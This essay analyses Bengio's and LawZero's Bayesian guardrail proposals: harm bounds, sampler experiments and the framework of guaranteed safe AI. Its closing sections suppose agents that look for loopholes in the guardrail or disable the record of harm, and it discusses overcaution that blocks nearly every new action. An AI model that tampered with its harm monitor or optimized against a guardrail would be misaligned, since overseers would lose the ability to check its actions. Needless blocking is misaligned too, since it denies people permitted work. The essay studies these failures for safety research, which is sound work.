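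The claim about generalization has held up well, but it is less certain that the network's output would show when it lacks information. An exact posterior is spread out when the data are uninformative. An amortized network only approximates that posterior, and on an unfamiliar input any part of the approximation can be wrong, including the spread. Bengio and colleagues conceded something close to this in 2026, when they described a single pass through a network as "potentially incoherent and brittle out of distribution", so their design does some of its computation when a question is asked.

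Alignment researchers who discussed Bengio's plan on an online forum raised the more practical objection that Bayesian machine learning has been around for a long time but is rarely used for large networks because it scales poorly. The usual substitute is an ensemble, in which developers train a few networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. One commenter argued that this already amounts to drawing a few samples from the posterior. Another recalled an attempt in 2021 to put a Bayesian classifier on top of a large language model, which did no better than an ensemble.

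This record is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't prove that the method fails. Small ensembles also tend to miss unlikely theories. If theories with a combined posterior probability of 1% predict harm, an ensemble of four independent samples will miss all of them about 96% of the time. A good amortized sampler could draw thousands of theories with little compute, but it would still have to represent the rare ones correctly, and experiments suggest that such samplers have the most trouble with this.

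### Experiments with amortized samplers

An early test of GFlowNet training beyond small graphs used language models. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models for tasks such as filling in a missing passage, which is hard for an ordinary language model because it writes from left to right and cannot easily sample a middle that fits a given ending. The same training can treat a chain of reasoning as a hidden explanation that connects a question to its answer, so the model learns to sample many good explanations instead of repeating the best-scoring one. Hu and colleagues found that this could be an effective alternative to maximum likelihood training and reward maximization, and that models adapted to multi-step reasoning and tool use from little data. These tasks show that the objective works with large networks, but they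 do not test whether a sampler finds every important explanation, since nobody knows the full set.

Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling*, tested this on artificial distributions with known modes. They compared an amortized sampler trained on its own samples with sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of candidates towards the target in stages and drops the poor ones. They then combined the two methods. The amortized sampler proposed the moves and was trained on the Monte Carlo results, and a buffer kept good examples from earlier rounds.

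The numbers below are Sinkhorn distances, which measure roughly how far the samples would have to move to match the true distribution. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable. In the 50-dimensional test, the methods could also use the slope of the target distribution.

| Method | 40 modes, 5 dimensions | 40 modes, 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized sampler, own samples only | 3,110 | 3,904 |
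| Sequential Monte Carlo alone | 1,788 | 24,241 (better of two versions) |
| Combination with buffer | 83 | 3,579 |

In five dimensions, the sampler that learned only from itself did worse than plain Monte Carlo. Choi and colleagues attribute this to "severe mode collapse", the failure in the S = 4 example. A developer could easily overlook it. In their other measurements, the collapsed sampler scored better than the combination (−5.2 against −11.5, where higher is better) on a measure that uses only the sampler's own draws. It scored far worse (3,157 against 2.3, where lower is better) on a companion measure that uses draws from the true distribution, but nobody has those draws in a real application, so only the first, misleading measure would be available.

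The 50-dimensional results give more support to Bengio's original idea, because the amortized sampler beat Monte Carlo by a wide margin and combining them helped only a little. Exploration therefore seems to matter most when the network has little information about where to search. Forty modes is also tiny compared with the space of theories about the world.

### Training LawZero's predictor

LawZero's predictor takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the probability is 0.05. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the network and the raw data could be the same as for current language models, but the training objective and the presentation of the data would change.

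Most text enters the dataset only as a record that somebody said something, as with the job applicant who says "I agree with you". The system must always include the truth of the claim among the possible explanations for why somebody said it. It therefore has to give a claim such as "the Earth is flat" its own probability, which can be very low even if many people repeat the claim. The objective also penalizes probabilities that contradict each other, which partly addresses the problem of fitting small pieces of theory together.

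The predictor can answer directly, as the marginalizer would, or it can average its answers over a few relevant hidden statements generated by a component called the Explainer. For a mathematical conjecture, the hidden statement might be a sketch of a proof, which could justify more confidence than a quick guess. The Explainer has much the same role as the theory sampler of 2023, but it generates explanations relevant to one question instead of covering all theories in advance.

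No one yet knows whether this works in practice. LawZero has apparently not published results from a trained predictor, and it plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. Bengio expects to start with a "scrappy" version that probably won't meet the conditions the mathematics assumes. He said LawZero still has to show on small models that the training improves honesty without reducing capability. Money is now less of an obstacle. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars.

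Ordinary models have become a baseline that is hard to beat. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven frontier models without LawZero's training give direct answers that match the averages implied by their other answers. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a news source is careful, and a 90% probability that a report is true if the source is careful and 40% if it is not. Together, these answers imply a 75% probability that the report is true, so a direct answer of 60% would be inconsistent. Potash asked for each number in a separate call so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

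GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, the least consistent model, had a gap more than four times that of GPT-6.1 Sol on the log-odds scale, which gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Some models stayed inconsistent when Potash reworded the questions, so asking again and averaging the answers would not fix the inconsistency. Larger gaps went with larger errors in all seven models, so the gap is a useful warning sign when the right answer is unknown.

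The best current models already answer questions like these so consistently that LawZero has little room to improve consistency. But the questions were easy in the way that matters most for Bengio's proposal, because each hidden variable had two or three possible values, which Potash supplied, and the true probabilities lay between 10% and 90%. A safety check has to deal with rare harms and with explanations that nobody has listed. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were about four times as far from the truth as from its own averages.

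## From a probability of harm to a bound on it

The threshold rule from the two-door example rejects action a in situation x if the average probability of harm, P(harm | x, a, D), is too high. In New Orleans, Bengio named two ways this rule could allow a fatal action. The correct theory may be "alone in its gang" in predicting danger, so the other theories outweigh it and keep the average low. Or the network may have missed the correct theory in training, so the average leaves it out.

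A low threshold gives some protection against the first problem, because the average includes the probability of harm predicted by the correct theory, weighted by that theory's posterior. If the correct theory has a posterior of 10%, an average below 1% means that the true probability of harm is below 10%. But if its posterior is one in a million, the average can stay below 1% even when the action is certain to cause harm.

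### No worse than any human

Bengio did not expect anyone to guarantee that a network covers every important theory, so he proposed a weaker guarantee, "not worse than any human". Developers would ensure that training covers all the theories people have written down. If the AI then approves an action, no human would have found that action outrageously dangerous. Bengio acknowledged that the action could still be very dangerous in a way nobody foresaw.

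In his February 2024 post, Bengio argued that human theories should have relatively high prior probability because an AI can specify a published theory by its reference, which takes far fewer bits than writing out a new one. The data would still rule out bad theories, such as conspiracy theories.

The guarantee does not cover dangers that no one has thought of. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930, when no published theory would have predicted the damage to ozone that was discovered decades later. A very capable AI would probably propose many actions with similarly unforeseen dangers. If a published theory implies a danger that nobody has worked out, the AI would have to work it out itself. Even when a theory that predicts the danger is included, the other theories can outweigh it.

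An audience member asked how to choose a prior that does not give zero probability to the theories that matter for safety. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so a theory that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the data. Bengio pointed to his prior over programs of any length, and said that researchers could compare priors by how well they predict held-out data. The prior over programs addresses the problem of zeros, but the held-out test is less reassuring, because a prior can predict ordinary data very well and still give too little weight to a theory about a rare catastrophe.

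*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a bad prior can keep the posterior from ever settling. A coin is fair, but the prior allows only two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and one that it is equally biased towards tails. The posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one wrong theory and near certainty in the other.

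### Searching for a cautious theory

The February post replaced the vote with a search. If any plausible theory predicts that an action causes major harm, the AI should not take it. The correct theory is one of the plausible ones, so if none of them predicts harm, the correct one doesn't either. To apply this, Bengio proposed looking for a theory θ whose joint probability with harm is above a threshold:

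P(θ, harm | x, a, D) > threshold

This joint probability is one theory's contribution to the average, so it can't exceed the average. At the same threshold, the search therefore blocks fewer actions than the original rule. Suppose that 1,000 theories each have a posterior of 0.001 and all predict that an action will certainly cause death. The average is 1, but each theory contributes only 0.001, so a search with a threshold of 0.01 doesn't block the action. The threshold has to be low compared with the correct theory's posterior, which nobody knows.

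The search can also fail because it is not thorough enough. Bengio suggested training a network to propose plausible theories that predict harm, much as a person thinks of a bad scenario and hesitates. A proof that no such theory exists would be better still, an approach he credited to his collaborator David Dalrymple.

Bengio sorted the network's possible errors by how dangerous they are. Rating a wrong theory as plausible is not too worrying, since it can only make the AI refuse more. Slightly wrong probabilities are manageable if developers can measure the error and leave a margin for it. The serious danger is that the network leaves out a theory, because the search can only find theories that the network generates.

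### Two bounds on the true probability of harm

The oracle paper, which Bengio and colleagues presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, formalized the search in theorems. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Taking the most pessimistic member's estimate would always be safe, but it would let even the least plausible member veto any action. The theorems therefore exclude theories below a certain level of plausibility.

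Proposition 3.3 applies to independent observations from one fixed distribution. It assumes that the theories can be put in a numbered list, that no two of them give the same probabilities to the observations, and that the true theory θ* has a prior above zero. Let θ̃ be the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. After enough observations,

P(harm | x, θ*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, θ̃, D)

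This is because the true theory eventually has a higher posterior than any other, so another theory can have a larger product of posterior and harm probability only if it predicts a higher probability of harm.

The proposition gives no figure for how many observations are enough. Its assumptions also exclude the case of the robot at the two doors, where both theories fit everything the robot can observe before it chooses.

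Proposition 4.5 allows observations that depend on each other and theories that make the same predictions. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. Let δ be the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δ × P(θ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

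P(harm | x, θ*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, θ, D) among the kept theories

at every time and in every situation. The proof uses the fact that the true theory generated the data, so the reciprocal of its posterior does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this reciprocal to a share price on which nobody can expect to profit. The chance that such a price ever rises twentyfold is at most one in twenty. With 95% probability, then, the posterior of the true theory never falls below a twentieth of its prior, and a small enough α always keeps it.

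Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The products add up to an average of 0.111. For Proposition 4.5, theory 2 has a third of the combined posterior of the first two theories (0.3/0.9), and theory 3 has a tenth of the total. Setting α to 0.2 therefore keeps the first two theories, and setting it to 0.05 keeps all three. If the true theory had a prior of 1/3, the results are:

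| Rule | Estimate of harm | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.111 | Not a bound on the true probability |
| Proposition 3.3 | 0.9 | Holds after enough independent data |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.2 | 0.05 | Holds with probability just under 40% |
| Proposition 4.5, α = 0.05 | 0.9 | Holds with probability just under 85% |

A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would approve the action in the third row and block it in the others. But the guarantee for the low estimate in that row is more likely than not to be worthless.

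Proposition 3.3 can also give a low estimate when there are too few data. If theory 1 predicted harm with probability 0.2, its product would be 0.12, the largest of the three. The estimate would then be 0.2, although theory 3 might be true.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a post about the paper, Bengio stressed that the approach needs unlimited computation in the limit, but not unlimited data. This is true of Proposition 4.5, which holds from the first observation, but Proposition 3.3 also needs enough data.

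### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a bandit game small enough to calculate the posterior exactly. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps. Each action has some of ten possible features, and its average reward is the number of those features that are on a hidden list. All 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible lists are equally likely at the start, and the agent learns about the list from its rewards, which include random noise. If a reward is above a set level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent favours actions with high expected reward, so it tends to choose the ones most likely to cause an explosion. The researchers had in mind cases where profit conflicts with safety.

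Four kinds of guardrail blocked any action whose estimated probability of harm was above a threshold. One of them used the true list, which a guardrail would not normally have. The researchers averaged the results over 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True list (cheating) | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 0.1 |
| Average over theories | No deaths at low thresholds; frequent deaths at higher ones, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail |
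| Proposition 3.3 | Very cautious, like Proposition 4.5 with a small α |
| Proposition 4.5 | Few deaths and little reward with a small α; many deaths with α near 1 |

A large α raised the reward only up to a point, because at a threshold of 0.1 agents began to lose more reward by dying early than they gained by taking extra risk. Under the cheating guardrail, agents die at that threshold because they take risks repeatedly. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times dies with probability 93%, even if every estimate is exact.

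With an intermediate α, the bound from Proposition 4.5 did about as well as the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. This is weak evidence against the bound, because the game favours the average. The computer draws the hidden list from the agent's prior, so the averaged probabilities are calibrated by design. A bound should be more useful when the prior is inaccurate, which the experiment did not test.

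A second test measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. The agent chose actions at random, with no guardrail and no deaths. For larger α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous actions, where an error matters less.

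The theorem guarantees little at those settings anyway. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. If α is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing.

### Where the guardrail fits in "guaranteed safe AI"

Bengio also coauthored a broader framework, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., May 2024), which defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In Bengio's proposal, these components are the posterior over theories, the harm event and the guardrail, respectively.

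The framework rates verifiers from 0 to 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need at least level 8. Probabilistic inference that becomes exact only with unlimited computation is at level 6, and a guardrail that relies on a neural network's estimates probably belongs there too. Proposition 4.5 with an exact posterior would come closer to level 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure, although its bound holds only with probability 1 − δ.

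Matt MacDermott, a coauthor of the oracle paper, told alignment researchers to think of its goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He expected many of them to object that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and he agreed.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on the oracle paper, raises the deeper objection that both bounds require the true theory to be in the set with a prior above zero. Checking this condition would mean checking that the AI's world model is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The note adds that if the condition fails, the bounds don't give even an approximate guarantee.

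The paper has a partial answer for when the true theory is missing. With independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But the closest theory on average may be badly wrong about a rare disaster, so the bound on harm does not follow. In reply to a similar worry, Dalrymple and colleagues say that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This seems a persuasive argument that such a model can exist, but developers can't tell from it whether they have one.

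### The cost of caution

The first open problem in the oracle paper is overcaution, since some simple theories may wrongly predict harm from safe actions however much data the AI has. The prior over programs makes this worse. Suppose the true theory takes 100 bits to write, about a dozen characters of text. Its prior is then roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and 95% confidence requires α below about 4 × 10⁻³². Suppose a rival theory is identical except for an extra 30-bit clause under which one untried action kills everyone. The rival is about a billion times less probable than the true theory, but α is so small that the guardrail still includes it. More data will not rule it out until someone tries the action. A similar rival could be written for almost any new action, so the guardrail would block nearly every new action.

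The paper suggests using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops this idea with an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimizing risky. The agent's average shortfall against the best mentor shrinks towards zero over time, and its own optimizing never triggers a given event with a simple description before a mentor has done so. This avoids paralysis, but the protection against disaster depends on the mentors not causing it first. The agent also uses a universal prior, and finding a version that a computer can run is future work.

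LawZero's designs mostly returned to averaging. The guardrail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) estimates the expected probability of harm across all plausible interpretations of the data. In the 2026 predictor paper, Bengio and colleagues propose blocking an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set amount. Harm that would happen anyway no longer counts against releasing the answer, which removes one source of overcaution.

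On the log-odds scale, however, raising a risk from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. A limit of 0.5 would block the first increase and allow the second, unless the designers set a floor below which changes in probability do not count. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe default, which may be false in an emergency. Many answers that each pass the check could also add up to a large risk, so the paper needs a separate assumption about the total risk.

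The 2024 bounds apply to harm under the true theory, but the 2026 theorem returns to averaging danger over theories, weighted by their posterior probability. This brings back an earlier problem. If the correct theory has little posterior weight, a predictor can count as safe under the theorem and still approve an action that the correct theory identifies as fatal. To get a more usable rule, LawZero gave up the part of the guarantee that addressed this problem.

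### Agents that look for loopholes

In the announcement for his November 2024 seminar, Bengio asked what could go wrong even with a perfect posterior, and whether training a network to estimate it could create loopholes "with an optimistic bias regarding harm", but he did not give his answers there. The oracle paper had partly answered the first question with its bounds and left the second open.

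Proposition 4.5 covers every possible action at once, so when its guarantee holds, an agent cannot find an exception by comparing more actions. A neural network's estimate of the bound lacks this property, so the problem of the red and green curves returns.

Testing the guardrail in advance may not reveal the loopholes. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that calibration can give a guarantee for a guardrail if the stream of proposed actions is fixed, though sometimes only by blocking everything. Once blocking changes what the agent proposes next, earlier test scores may no longer predict how the guardrail will perform. The 2026 predictor paper has a similar limit. Bengio and colleagues argue that more training makes confident mistakes rare on the queries the system normally receives, but they leave adversarial queries out of scope. As future work, they suggest estimating the predictor's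 own error and making the guardrail stricter where that error is large.

An agent could also tamper with the record of harm. In the oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one in which harm is what actually happens and one in which harm is whatever the system records. Both theories fit the data equally well while the recording works. If the agent disables it, later data will favour the wrong theory. A small enough α can keep both theories in the set until then. If tampering counts as harm under the correct theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt. This is the paper's best answer to the keyboard example, but it requires the AI to recognize tampering before it has ever seen any.

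The remaining open problems are about getting the inputs. A full theory of the world is too large to search at run time, so the paper suggests bounds based on partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell themselves before a risky decision. Someone also has to define harm. In the February post, Bengio rejected having people label examples, because a network could fit the labels without learning the concept. He wanted the AI to consider many interpretations of a description in ordinary language, perhaps one based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues accepted that a definition able to withstand optimization would arguably solve alignment on its own. They argue that their definition can be imperfect because training never optimizes against it, but an agent trying to get past the guardrail would optimize against it.
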